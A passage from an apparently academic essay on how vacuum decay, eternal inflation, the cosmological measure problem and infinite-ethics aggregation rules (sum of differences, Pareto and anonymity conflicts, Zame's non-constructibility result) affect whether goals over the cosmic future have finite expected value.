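Under a cosmological constant, a bubble can reach us only from within the horizon. Let H be the constant expansion rate. A bubble that formed a time s ago has reached us by now only if it started within the distance

(1 − e^(−Hs))/H,

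which approaches 1/H for large s. At late times, each further unit of time therefore adds a sphere's worth of spacetime, (4π/3)/H³, to the past light cone. The chance of survival along one path falls as

exp(−4πεHt/3), where ε = Γ/H⁴.

The number ε is how many bubbles form, on average, in a volume of 1/H³ during one *Hubble time*, 1/H. On Ord's figures, the Hubble time will be 17.3 billion years.

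Meanwhile space expands, and a region's volume grows as exp(3Ht). Multiplying this by the chance of survival gives the expected surviving volume, which grows as

exp((3 − 4πε/3)Ht).

Bousso (2012), in *New Scale Factor Measure*, uses the same growth rate for an expanding vacuum that can decay.

Suppose that ε is 0.1, so that the hazard is 0.42 per Hubble time. A civilisation that stays in one place and produces one unit of value per Hubble time can expect a total of

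∫ e^(−0.42x) dx = 1/0.42 ≈ 2.4 units,

where x counts Hubble times from zero to infinity. But the expected surviving volume grows about 13-fold in each Hubble time. After ten Hubble times, any given place has only a 1.5 per cent chance of having survived, yet the expected surviving volume is about 160 billion times the original volume. If value is proportional to volume, its expected total is infinite.

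This divergence stops only when bubbles destroy space faster than expansion creates it. That requires 4πε/3 to exceed 3, so ε must be greater than 9/(4π), or about 0.72. At exactly this threshold, the expected surviving volume stays constant, so its total value over endless time is still infinite. The table assumes that the original volume, like the local civilisation, is worth one unit per Hubble time.

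| ε | Hazard per Hubble time | Expected total, one local civilisation | Expected total, value proportional to volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.042 | 24 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 2.4 | infinite |
| 9/(4π) | 3 | 0.33 | infinite |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

A civilisation that spreads to other galaxies still has a finite expected total, because expansion doesn't create new galaxies. If it could settle all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable region at once, and each produced one unit per Hubble time, the expected total would be about 48 billion units for ε = 0.1. Spreading out also makes it more likely that somebody survives for a long time. The expected total becomes infinite only if value grows exponentially, at least as fast as the chance of survival falls. Random fluctuations could meet this condition, because their number is proportional to the volume of empty space.

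For the Standard Model's central estimate, ε is about 10^(−605). Under a cosmological constant, any given place then lasts about 10^615 years on average. This is much longer than the quoted lifetime of 10^161 years, because the horizon limits where bubbles can come from. It is still far shorter than the wait of e^(10^66) for a Boltzmann brain, so the vacuum within a single horizon would almost certainly decay before the first brain appeared. A goal covering only this region would therefore have a finite expected total even if fluctuations are real, but a goal covering all surviving space would not, because that space grows almost as fast as it would without decay.

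If dark energy fades to nothing, no horizon keeps distant bubbles away. In a flat universe dominated by matter, V₄ grows as t⁴, so the chance of survival falls faster than any exponential, while volume grows only as t². Any constant positive decay rate, however small, then makes both expected totals finite. If a tiny positive cosmological constant remains, exponential expansion eventually resumes, and the expected total proportional to volume is again infinite unless ε exceeds the threshold.

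### The trans-Planckian limit

A conjecture about quantum gravity implies that a vacuum like ours can't last nearly as long as the Standard Model suggests. Expansion stretches quantum fluctuations, and those that grow larger than the horizon distance 1/H freeze into ordinary, classical irregularities. Bedroya and Vafa (2019), in *Trans-Planckian Censorship and the Swampland*, proposed that this never happens to fluctuations that began smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which ordinary ideas of space probably fail. If H is constant, expansion stretches lengths by a factor of e^(Hτ) over a time τ. The stretched Planck length must remain below 1/H, so in Planck units

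τ < (1/H) ln(1/H).

The logarithm is about 140, which limits the lifetime of our vacuum to 2.4 trillion years.

The main support for the conjecture comes from string theory, the best-developed candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. The known string solutions obey the conjecture where physicists can calculate reliably, and *On the Origin and Fate of Our Universe* (2025) calls this strong evidence. *TCC in the interior of moduli space* (2024) extends the argument to fields that roll through less well understood regions, provided they end up in a well-understood one. But metastable vacua, the case that matters for this limit, remain an exception to that argument.

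The conjecture also conflicts with well-known proposals for building a vacuum like ours in string theory. These proposals give the vacuum a lifetime of about e^(c/Λ), where c is a number of ordinary size, so the exponent is roughly 10^122. Bedroya and Vafa note that nobody has fully realised these proposals in a concrete string model. Burgess, de Alwis and Quevedo (2020), in *Cosmological Trans-Planckian Conjectures are not Effective*, argue that a theory of the later universe can be reliable even if its fluctuations began below the Planck length. They conclude that present evidence doesn't require the conjecture, though they don't claim to refute it.

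Even if the conjecture is true, it may not make every goal finite. An average local lifetime of 140 Hubble times requires an ε of only about 0.0017, far below the threshold of 0.72, so the surviving volume would still grow forever. If the conjecture also forbids the rare regions that last much longer than average, it rules out this growth. Bedroya and colleagues drop the logarithm and require Γ to exceed H⁴, which puts ε above the threshold. *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (2026) finds that the answer for false vacua depends on how one interprets the conjecture, and treats its status as open.

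### Page's argument for rapid decay

An argument about Boltzmann brains uses the same threshold of 9/(4π). *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* (Page, 2006) assumes that a good theory must not make orderly observations like ours extremely unusual. A given region of expanding space contains finitely many ordinary observers, so it must not also produce infinitely many Boltzmann brains. If brains form at a steady rate, their expected number is finite only if the expected surviving volume, added up over all time, is finite. The vacuum must therefore decay at a rate above (9/(4π))H⁴.

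Using the measurements available in 2006, Page calculated that the universe has at least an even chance of decaying within the next 19 billion years. At the slowest decay rate his calculation allows, the chance of decay would now be about one in 96 billion per year. It would rise to about one in 6 billion per year as the expansion became exponential and the past light cone grew.

Page had earlier found that a universe ending everywhere at a fixed date could last about 10^60 years before Boltzmann brains outnumbered ordinary observers. Random decay leads to a much shorter limit because it always leaves some regions intact. If these regions grow faster than bubbles destroy them, they eventually contain infinitely many brains, however rare brains are.

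Nothing in known physics suggests such rapid decay. The required rate is about 10^605 times the Standard Model's central estimate. Page considered one mechanism from string theory and found that the mass of a hypothetical particle, the gravitino, would have to lie in a range only 0.6 per cent wide. The need for observers can't explain this coincidence, because ordinary observers could also exist if the vacuum decayed more slowly. Rapid decay here might not solve the problem, because if the vacuum decays more slowly in some other part of the universe where brains can form, infinitely many brains would appear there.

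The conclusion also depends on how one compares infinite numbers of observers. Bousso describes ways of counting under which Boltzmann brains don't dominate even without rapid decay, given plausible assumptions about the available vacua. Page's later proposal to give less weight to later times has the same effect. He acknowledged in 2006 that his counting rule might be wrong, that brains might not form, and that dark energy might not be constant. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) treats rapid decay as one possibility among several. The argument gives a reason to doubt at least one of its assumptions, but little reason to expect vacuum decay within 20 billion years.

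### Which goals the hazard makes finite

With a constant hazard of vacuum decay, the expected total value is finite for a goal that concerns one civilisation or a fixed number of galaxies, if the value that each produces per unit of time has an upper limit. For a goal whose value grows with the volume of surviving space, the expected total is still infinite unless dark energy fades completely or the vacuum decays faster than the threshold rate. Even the finite result requires certainty that the hazard isn't zero, and measurements of the top quark still allow an absolutely stable vacuum. As with Boltzmann brains, even a tiny chance that value continues for ever makes the expected total infinite.

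## Eternal inflation and the measure problem

If a vacuum with positive energy decays more slowly than the threshold rate, bubbles keep forming in it but never fill it. Cosmologists call this *eternal inflation*. Some bubbles may become universes with their own galaxies and observers, so the process can produce infinitely many of both. Evaluating a goal over the entire cosmic future then requires adding up or averaging infinite amounts. Cosmologists have the same difficulty when they try to calculate probabilities.

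### How inflation becomes eternal

The energy of a field would have driven the inflation before the hot Big Bang. Inflation ends when the field drops to a low energy, and the energy it loses turns into hot matter and radiation.

Inflation can become eternal in two ways. In one, the field starts in a metastable vacuum of high energy, which decays by forming bubbles. Inflation ends inside each bubble, where a hot universe begins, while the space between the bubbles continues to inflate. In the other, the field rolls slowly downhill while quantum fluctuations push it up or down at random. Volume grows about 20-fold (by a factor of e³) in each Hubble time. If the fluctuations keep at least one in 20 of the resulting regions from rolling lower, the inflating volume never shrinks. Wherever they push the field upwards, space also expands faster.

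Guth and Vanchurin (2011) write in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* that almost all models of inflation seem to become eternal, and that the exceptions look contrived to many physicists. Bousso reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about the early universe. A single metastable vacuum with positive energy is enough for eternal inflation, and the accelerating expansion suggests that we live in one. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, our vacuum would have to decay within a few billion years to prevent eternal inflation, but the decay rate estimated from the Standard Model is far slower.

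String theory would add variety, though this argument doesn't need it. Nomura (2012), in *Quantum Mechanics, Gravity, and the Multiverse*, cites estimates of around 10^1000 possible vacua, each with its own particles, forces and vacuum energy. Eternal inflation could produce all of them somewhere. That would help explain why the cosmological constant is about 120 orders of magnitude smaller than physicists would naively expect. In 1987 Steven Weinberg pointed out that galaxies can't form where the constant is much larger than the density of matter, so observers should exist only where it is small. Guth and Vanchurin call this the most plausible explanation known to many physicists.

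### Why ratios of infinite counts depend on the cutoff

In an eternally inflating universe, anything that can happen occurs infinitely often. Infinitely many people win the lottery and infinitely many lose, so it is unclear what it means for winning to be rare. Physicists want to define the relative probability of two kinds of event as N_A/N_B, the ratio of how often they happen, but both numbers are infinite. This is the *measure problem*. The usual remedy is a *cutoff measure*, which counts events up to a boundary in spacetime and then moves the boundary outward indefinitely.

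The ratio then usually approaches a definite value, but that value depends on how one counts. Guth and Vanchurin compare this to asking what fraction of the whole numbers are even. In the usual order, the fraction approaches one half. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …, with two odd numbers before each even one, it approaches one third, although every number appears exactly once.

Exponential growth causes trouble even when everyone agrees to count events in order of time. Suppose one event of type A happens at the first step, two at the second, four at the third and so on, and one B follows each A after a fixed delay.

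| Step | As so far | Bs so far, one-step delay | Bs so far, two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 511 | 255 |

After n steps there have been 2^n − 1 As. With a one-step delay there have been 2^(n−1) − 1 Bs, so the ratio of As to Bs approaches two. With a delay of k steps, it approaches 2^k. Yet each A has exactly one B, so pairing them gives a ratio of one.

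A later cutoff doesn't make the ratio of As to Bs approach one, because the latest step always contains about half of all the As so far, and their Bs are still to come. If only one A happened at each step, the ratio after n steps would be n/(n − 1), which does approach one. In eternal inflation, counts grow exponentially at late times, as e^(γt), so an event that follows another after a delay Δt is counted only e^(−γΔt) times as often.

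### What the main measures predict

Counting everything up to a given time requires a definition of "the same time" for regions that can never exchange signals. General relativity gives no unique definition, and Nomura notes that a carefully chosen boundary can produce any ratio between counts.

The *proper time* measure starts from some surface in the inflating region, follows paths from it into the future, and counts everything that happens before clocks carried along those paths reach a chosen cutoff time. It is the simplest choice, but cosmologists have rejected it because its predictions are badly wrong. The fastest inflation anywhere sets the growth rate, and the number of new universes may grow by a factor of e every 10^(−38) seconds. At any cutoff, almost all universes have therefore only just formed. This bias toward young universes is called the *youngness paradox*. For example,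 our microwave background is now 2.725 kelvin and was 3 kelvin a little over a billion years ago. Nomura estimates that, under this measure, observing 3 kelvin should be about 10^(10^59) times as likely as observing 2.725. Most observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which arise from fluctuations while their universe is still far too hot for ordinary life.

The *scale factor* measure counts everything until distances between neighbouring paths have stretched by a given factor. When lengths double, volume grows eightfold whether the doubling takes a fraction of a second or 12 billion years, so fast inflation brings no advantage. Younger universes are still more common, but only slightly. In our region, the volume takes more than 3 billion years to double, which corresponds to one step in the example above.

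The original definition of this measure breaks down inside galaxies, where space isn't expanding. Bousso therefore proposed counting every point whose scale factor is below a given value. The scale factor shrinks again in collapsing regions, so this version includes infinitely many separate pieces of spacetime, but he shows that their total contribution is finite.

Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, place both measures in a family labelled by a number β, with β = 1 for proper time and β = 0 for the scale factor. They argue that any β above zero brings back the youngness problem and any β below zero makes Boltzmann brains dominate, so β must be zero to extremely high precision. A rough calculation suggests that youngness alone isn't quite so demanding. Let the fastest inflation have the expansion rate F and our region the rate H. For each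 Hubble time of age, the number of universes then falls by a factor of

exp(3(F/H)^β).

With F/H at about 10^56, this factor is e³ for β = 0, about e^11 for β = 0.01 and about e^(1,200,000) for β = 0.1. So an error of 0.01 might be tolerable, but one of 0.1 would be disastrous.

The *causal patch* measure counts only the events that can influence the end point of a single path through spacetime, and averages over the possible histories, without using a universal time. Its main success is predicting a cosmological constant that starts to dominate at about the time when observers exist, as ours does. Larger constants are more common among the possible vacua, but they dominate earlier, and once they do, matter and observers leave the patch exponentially fast.

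| Measure | Events it counts | Main result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper time | up to the same clock reading | nearly all observers are extremely young | contradicts what we see |
| Scale factor | up to the same amount of stretching | mild preference for young universes | needs extra rules or a new definition inside galaxies |
| Causal patch | those that can influence the end of one path | explains the size of the cosmological constant | can depend on the universe's starting state |

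Linde and Noorbala add that the scale factor and causal patch measures avoid Boltzmann brains only if, roughly, every vacuum decays faster than it produces them. Our vacuum easily meets this condition on the Standard Model estimate. But if each of an enormous number of other vacua had an independent 50 per cent chance of meeting it, the chance that all of them do would be practically zero.

They also tested whether predictions change smoothly when inflation is long but not eternal. In their model, a field can roll left or right with equal probability, and inflation lasts longer on one side, stretching lengths there by an extra factor of e^N. If inflation isn't eternal and the universe is finite, one can count everything, and the longer side has e^(3N) times the volume. In the eternal case, the scale factor measure compares regions that have stretched equally. Those on the longer side started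 earlier, when such regions were fewer by a factor of about e^(3N), which cancels their extra volume. The predicted ratio between the two sides therefore jumps from e^(3N) to one when inflation becomes eternal.

The proper time measure also jumps. The causal diamond measure, a close relative of the causal patch, changes smoothly only if the slow roll lasts long enough. Only the *stationary* measure, which Linde had helped to develop, always changed smoothly. It starts a separate count for each kind of region when that kind begins to grow at a steady rate. A goal that took its weights from the scale factor measure could therefore fail the stability test, since a tiny change in the physics of inflation could reverse its ranking of two options.

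### Whether time ends at the cutoff

With a one-step delay, about half of the As below the cutoff have no B. Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) argue in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* that such gaps are real. They imagine observers throughout the universe who look at their watches at one o'clock and again at two. Any purely geometric cutoff falls between the two moments for some observers, so fewer observations of two o'clock (N₂) than of one o'clock (N₁) fall below it. If probabilities are relative frequencies below the cutoff, someone who has seen one o'clock has a probability of 1 − N₂/N₁ of never seeing two. Nothing in ordinary physics would stop an observer from seeing two o'clock, so Bousso and colleagues conclude that time itself must end for those who don't.

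Bousso and colleagues calculate a 50 per cent chance that time will end for us within 3.7 billion years under the causal patch measure. The scale factor measure gives 3.3 billion years, about the time space takes to double in volume. Under the proper time measure, time would almost certainly end within the next second. Under the causal patch measure, nobody could see time end for someone else, because an observer would reach the boundary before any light from the event arrived.

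One could object that the interrupted lives are an artefact of counting. A census of everyone born before today contains people who haven't yet turned 80, but that doesn't mean they never will. Bousso and colleagues reply that a census samples a population that exists independently of it, so one could check the sample against the whole. In eternal inflation, the whole population is infinite and has no well-defined relative frequencies, so the cutoff has to define the population.

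Guth and Vanchurin devised a puzzle that seems to support this view. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether you take a short nap or a long one. When you wake, you don't know which you took. Suppose the number of such experiments grows by a factor of Z in the extra time the long nap takes. Before any late cutoff, awakenings from short naps are then Z times as common as awakenings from long ones, so the probability that yours was short is Z/(Z + 1), or 90 per cent if Z is 9. It was 50 per cent when you fell asleep. If time can end, this change makes sense, because some long sleepers never wake, and so waking is evidence for a short nap.

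Guth and Vanchurin nevertheless reject an end of time. However large N is, half of the whole numbers up to N can't be doubled without passing N, but nobody concludes that there is a largest number. Mathematicians define the whole numbers by a starting point and a rule for reaching the next one. Physicists could similarly define the entire multiverse by a starting state and the laws that govern what follows, without any cutoff. The cutoff would then serve only to define ratios, and no observer would ever reach it.

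They accept a strange consequence, which they call *time-delay bias*. Results that arrive sooner are more common, so a sleeper who wakes should still bet on the short nap. If the sleeper then goes back to sleep and wakes at the same time after the toss however the coin landed, the probability of the short nap returns to 50 per cent.

Their reply shows that a cutoff measure doesn't require time to end. Bousso and colleagues present their own conclusion as conditional. Someone who is sure that time can't end may instead deny that inflation is eternal, that a geometric boundary is the right way to define probabilities, or that probabilities are relative frequencies. The figure of 3.3 billion years follows from a rule for counting, and no known physical process would end time then. But if time doesn't end, the sleeper's probabilities change twice even though nothing unexpected has happened.

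### Olum's axioms

Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, proposes two conditions that any measure should meet:

- If time passes and you learn nothing new, your probabilities should stay the same, provided that no observer's existence could have begun or ended in the meantime.
- If observers who can't tell themselves apart are together, they should agree on the chance of anything that they can all observe.

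He then describes a machine that creates three observers every hour, forever. In each group, one observer has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards, but none of them has looked. The three can talk to one another and know that exactly one of them has the blue card, so by the second condition each must assign a probability of 1/3 to having it.

Later the machine silently regroups everyone into pairs. One red observer from hour N joins the blue observer from hour 2N − 1, and the other joins the blue observer from hour 2N. Everyone knew the plan from the start, so nobody has learned anything, and the first condition keeps each observer's chance of having a blue card at 1/3. But the partners know that exactly one of them has a blue card, so the second condition makes the chance 1/2, and no measure can meet both conditions.

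The contradiction requires infinitely many observers. If the machine stopped after ten hours, it would have made 10 blue and 20 red observers, and 10 of the red ones would never find a partner. Anyone who did find one would have learned something, and could properly raise their probability of being blue from 1/3 to 1/2. An end of time resolves the problem in the same way, but Olum objects that a finite universe wouldn't have needed a measure. He sees no reason to invent a cutoff for an infinite universe and then treat it as physical.

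Real eternal inflation poses less of a problem than the machine. *Pocket-based* measures first assign a probability to each kind of bubble universe and then one to each place inside it. They never cut off a life partway through, so in simple cases they satisfy both conditions. But because they include the whole empty future of each bubble, Boltzmann brains dominate. They also tend to predict that matter is either far more or far less clumpy than we observe, and they fail once bubbles collide. Olum concludes that no acceptable measure meets his conditions.

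Guth and Vanchurin would give up the first condition, but Noorbala and Vanchurin are less willing to. In *Geocentric cosmology* (2010), they show that most cutoff measures violate basic rules of probability when physicists apply them repeatedly to local experiments, and propose replacing the infinite multiverse with the finite region that a given observer can access.

### Measures as beliefs about one's location

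In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, the philosophers Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) interpret a measure as a set of *priors* about where in the universe one is. Priors are the degrees of confidence that a reasonable person would have before considering any evidence. Suppose the world is an endless chessboard of black and white houses, with one person locked inside each. Dorr and Arntzenius think each person should be 50 per cent confident of being in a black house. No ratio of infinite numbers justifies this, but the ways of counting that give a different answer are far more complicated, and simplicity is a legitimate reason for preferring one prior to another.

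Simple ways of counting sometimes disagree. In another of Dorr and Arntzenius's examples, rows of ever smaller houses approach a cliff. Each black house has a grey one halfway between it and the edge, and each grey house has a white one halfway between it and the edge. Along a line towards the cliff, a third of the houses are black. Along a line parallel to the cliff, black houses are twice as common as grey ones and grey ones twice as common as white ones, so 4/7 are black. This example has the same structure as the one with As and Bs, with a C added one step after each B. Dorr and Arntzenius recommend averaging the answers that the simple rules give, with more weight on simpler rules.

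Evidence then largely determines how much weight each measure keeps. The proper time measure makes our observations almost impossible, so it loses practically all its weight once we take those observations into account. On this account, the existence of several measures, some of them absurd, is no reason to disbelieve in an infinite universe. Dorr and Arntzenius also see no reason to believe in an additional fact about which measure "nature subscribes to", in Tegmark's phrase. A measure describes reasonable uncertainty about where one is, and the physical facts can be complete without it.

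Researchers disagree about what those priors should be. *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) argues that the available information narrows the justified choices to essentially two. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine priors that favour some locations over others, which would help avoid the conclusion that one is probably a Boltzmann brain. They find that such a bias creates its own puzzles, including conflicts with the principle that one's confidence should match known objective chances.

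### Weights for predictions and weights for values

A total or average of value over an eternally inflating universe needs a cutoff just as a probability does.

The cutoff can even determine whether a world counts as good or bad. Let each A in the example be a hardship worth −1, and let each B be a benefit worth 1.5 that comes to the same person one step later. Every life is then worth 0.5 in total. After n steps the running total is

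−(2^n − 1) + 1.5(2^(n−1) − 1) = −2^(n−2) − 0.5,

which falls without limit. If one adds up complete lives instead, the total rises without limit. A goal that uses the time cutoff would rank this world of good lives below an empty one.

The scale factor measure has almost no such effect within a human lifetime, since a delay of 80 years lowers an event's weight by about one part in 60 million. But a benefit 10 billion years from now would have about 15 per cent of the weight of the same benefit today, and impartiality forbids this discounting. With the proper time measure, a benefit just one second from now would have almost no weight.

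Cosmologists choose measures to predict what observers see, not for their fairness. They can test those predictions against observations, but they can't test how much a later life matters that way. If Dorr and Arntzenius are right that a measure only describes uncertainty about one's own location, then even the measure that predicts best gives no direct reason to weigh other people's welfare in the same way.

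In *Spacetime Average Density (SAD) Cosmological Measures*, Page (2014) suggests giving a human observation much more weight than an ant's, which helps explain why we find ourselves human although ants are far more numerous. That may be a good reason to use the weighting to predict what we will observe, but it has no bearing on how much an ant's pain matters. One of his proposed measures cuts off each universe at the time when the average density of observations so far is highest. A goal with the same cutoff would ignore everything that happened afterwards.

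Olum's problem also affects one remaining way of using a predictive measure for value. Someone might still judge a world by how good it would be to live in it without knowing who one would be, which would make the probabilities of being each person the right weights. The chance of having a blue card is 1/3 before the regrouping and 1/2 after it, so if a blue card meant a happy life, the regrouping would make the same world better without changing anyone's life.

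Limiting a goal to the affectable region doesn't necessarily avoid the infinities either. Under a cosmological constant, that region contains a finite number of today's galaxies, but infinitely many bubbles will form in it if our vacuum decays more slowly than the threshold rate. Whether any of them could support life depends on which other vacua exist. It is also doubtful that our acts would make a difference inside them, because expansion tends to erase disturbances.

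### Whether eternal inflation occurs

Bousso and colleagues think only a new principle could rule out eternal inflation, since it follows from general relativity if one sufficiently long-lived vacuum with positive energy exists. Ordinary field theory doesn't forbid such a vacuum, and string theory appears to contain many. They also argue that it would be odd to accept slow-roll inflation but exclude eternal inflation, because slow-roll inflation requires an unusually flat energy curve, while eternal inflation needs only a dip in the curve.

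Piccirilli, León and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Eternal Inflation*, challenge the slow-roll version. Like Boddy and colleagues, they deny that quantum uncertainty makes a field actually fluctuate when nothing measures it, as in the early universe. But without real fluctuations, nothing would have produced the slight unevenness from which galaxies grew. Piccirilli and colleagues therefore assume that quantum states collapse spontaneously and at random. These collapses produce real fluctuations, which could make inflation eternal again, so they adjust the collapse rate to weaken the longest-wavelength fluctuations.

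Their model predicts slightly less variation in the microwave background over the largest angles than the standard model does, and astronomers have observed less there. It fits the Planck satellite's data, which constrain one of its two new parameters but don't favour any particular value of the other. Because it fits the data while avoiding eternal inflation, the model shows that slow-roll inflation need not lead to eternal inflation. It is weaker evidence that inflation ended everywhere, because the collapse rate was designed to have that effect. The model also doesn't stop a metastable vacuum from inflating for ever.

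Shimon (2026), in *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology*, lists the measure problem among the weaknesses of inflation and proposes an alternative to inflation. If the observable universe is a tiny part of a much larger and older spacetime, it could look smooth and flat because we see so little of that spacetime. Current observations can't distinguish this proposal's pattern of early unevenness from the standard one. But the proposal keeps a positive cosmological constant, so Bousso's argument still applies to the future unless our vacuum decays quickly.

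The strict form of the trans-Planckian conjecture would force such a decay, and fading dark energy would leave no positive vacuum energy here to drive endless expansion. Nomura keeps eternal inflation but reinterprets it. In his proposal, the many universes are branches of a single quantum state, described from one observer's reference frame, and the probabilities come from quantum mechanics without a cutoff. In 2026, *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* still called the measure problem unsolved.

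Olum warns against treating that failure as evidence that the universe is finite, since a situation can exist even if nobody knows how to reason about it. Better measurements of dark energy could weaken the case for eternal inflation in our own future, but they would reveal little about whether inflation from before the Big Bang continues in regions too distant to observe.

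## Adding up value over infinitely many places and times

If inflation continues in regions too distant to observe, or if space is infinite, infinitely many people exist whom we can never affect. A goal over the entire cosmos still includes their lives. Even if an agent knows exactly what each of its acts would lead to, and so has to compare only outcomes and not prospects, it needs a way to decide which of two infinite worlds is better.

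### Paralysis

Bostrom calls a world *canonically infinite* if, for some fixed amount ε above zero, infinitely many things in it are each worth at least ε and infinitely many others are each worth −ε or less. These things could be people, experiences or whole societies. The total good and the total bad are then both infinite. In the ordinary arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding a finite amount makes no difference (∞ + 1 = ∞), so if nobody can do more than a finite amount of good or harm, no act changes either total. A utilitarian who accepted this would have to be indifferent between ending world hunger and causing a famine, a problem Bostrom calls *infinitarian paralysis*.

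Many other theories have the same problem. A finite act can't change the average of infinitely many lives, or a total that gives extra weight to the worst off. Some theories combine a concern for overall well-being with duties to particular people, and in an infinite world only the duties would still affect what anyone should do. Changing the account of what has value doesn't help, because happiness, virtue and the appreciation of beauty would all occur infinitely often. Changing the aggregation rule is more promising.

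### Adding differences instead of totals

An agent can compare two worlds without knowing the total of either. The *sum of differences* rule subtracts the value at each location in one outcome from the value at the same location in the other, and then adds up the results. A location that doesn't exist in an outcome counts as 0. Tarsney and Wilkinson give this example:

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
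|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Second outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences between the outcomes add up to −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the first outcome is better. The rule can also compare worlds that differ everywhere, as long as the order of adding doesn't matter. If everyone has 2 in one world and 1 in another, the differences add up to +∞ in any order, so the first world is better. It is still better if one person in the second world has 3, because a single −1 can't offset infinitely many +1s.

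Almost every proposal for comparing infinite worlds agrees with this rule where it applies. Under the rule, an agent can ignore everything its choice doesn't affect, because the differences in value there are all zero, so the infinite size of the universe is not an obstacle by itself. If an act affects only finitely many locations, its ranking is the same under a goal over the entire cosmos as under a goal over those locations alone.

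The rule fails when a choice brings infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses. In one of Bostrom's examples, an immortal can have days worth 3, 2, 3, 2, … or days worth 4, 0, 4, 0, …. Subtracting the second sequence from the first gives −1, 2, −1, 2, …. The total rises without limit if we add one loss for each gain, but falls without limit if we add three losses for each gain.

Most people would choose the first life. Tarsney and Wilkinson also describe two possible societies with infinitely many members. Well-being levels are 2, 6, 2, 6, … in the first and 3, 4, 3, 4, … in the second. The differences are again −1, 2, −1, 2, …, but some people would prefer the second, more equal society. Any rule that uses only the differences must treat the two cases alike.

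The sum of differences also fails when an act determines which people will exist. Suppose two acts would each lead to infinitely many equally happy lives, but for different people. Each person who exists only if the first act is chosen contributes +1, and each person who exists only if the second is chosen contributes −1, so the sum has no definite value. If random fluctuations never stop and present acts alter them, as Schwitzgebel and Barandes suggest, every choice has this problem.

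### Principles that conflict

Under *unrestricted anonymity*, two worlds are equally good if the same number of locations have each level of value, whichever locations they are. Those two futures would then be equally good, because they contain equally many lives at each level of well-being. But in an infinite world, unrestricted anonymity contradicts *weak Pareto*, the principle that a world is better if every location in it has more value.

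To see why, imagine one person for every whole number, positive, negative or zero, where person n has well-being n. If everyone gains one unit, the world improves by weak Pareto. But it still has exactly one person at each whole-number level, so by unrestricted anonymity it is only as good as before. The proof also works when well-being is bounded. Person n could instead have well-being n/(1 + |n|), which always lies between −1 and 1, and everyone could move up to the level of person n + 1.

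Most proposals keep Pareto and give up unrestricted anonymity. But Pareto for persons can conflict with Pareto for places or times. The philosopher James Cain imagined an infinite world of immortal people who are all happy at first. A sphere of suffering starts at one point and grows at a steady speed, and everyone it reaches suffers forever. At any moment, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy. Yet each person is happy for a finite time and then suffers forever. Swapping happiness and suffering gives a world that is worse at every moment but better for every person.

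An example with finite lives, adapted from Frank Arntzenius, shows the contradiction precisely. One tenant after another occupies a room, forever. If each tenant lives for 100 years at 10 units of well-being a year, each life contains 1,000 units. If each lives for 1,000 years at 9 units a year, each life contains 9,000. The long lives are better for every tenant, but the short lives are better in every year. Adding up by person or by year gives the same total in a finite world, so total utilitarians only have to say which matters when the world is infinite.

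Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, gives priority to persons over positions in space and time, while Wilkinson does the reverse. Most people care about well-being because it matters to someone, and Askell's choice is closer to that reason, but it leaves far more worlds unranked.

### Rankings that nobody can write down

*Finite anonymity* is a weaker form of impartiality. It requires only that a world stay equally good when finitely many locations exchange values, and it is compatible with weak Pareto. For an endless sequence of generations, a partial ranking that satisfies both is easy to define. One sequence is better than another if some exchange of values among finitely many of its generations would leave it at least as good as the other for every generation and better for at least one. But this ranking leaves many pairs of sequences unranked.

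In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a ranking of every pair exists. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without a rule for making them. The proof therefore gives no method for determining how the ranking orders the difficult pairs.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that this weakness isn't limited to Svensson's method. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies both principles, and draw two sequences at random, with each generation's well-being anywhere from 0 to 1. If the ranking is regular enough, the first sequence has a definite probability of beating the second. Exchanges among finitely many generations never affect the result, so by a theorem about random sequences, this probability must be 0 or 1. It can't be 1, because the second sequence is equally likely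 to beat the first. So it is 0, and almost all sequences tie with one another.

Weak Pareto makes it impossible for almost all sequences to tie. We can set a ceiling slightly below 1 for each generation, with the ceilings approaching 1 so fast that more than half of all sequences stay below them in every generation. Every generation in these sequences can then gain a little, and weak Pareto ranks each improved sequence above the original. The improved sequences also make up more than half of the total, and almost every one of them is better than a sequence that ties with almost all others. More than half of all sequences would then be better than a typical one, which contradicts the result that almost all of them tie.

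No complete ranking that satisfies both principles can be that regular. Zame concludes from this that, for any explicitly defined ranking, the standard axioms of mathematics aren't enough to prove that it is complete and satisfies both. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2010) uses a different argument to reach the same conclusion, that every ranking satisfying both principles either is incomplete or has no explicit description.

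Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, found an error in one of Zame's preliminary theorems, which stated that rankings of this kind leave almost all pairs without a strict winner. They prove that a complete ranking can have a strict winner in almost every pair. Zame's main results still hold, so nobody can write such a ranking down.

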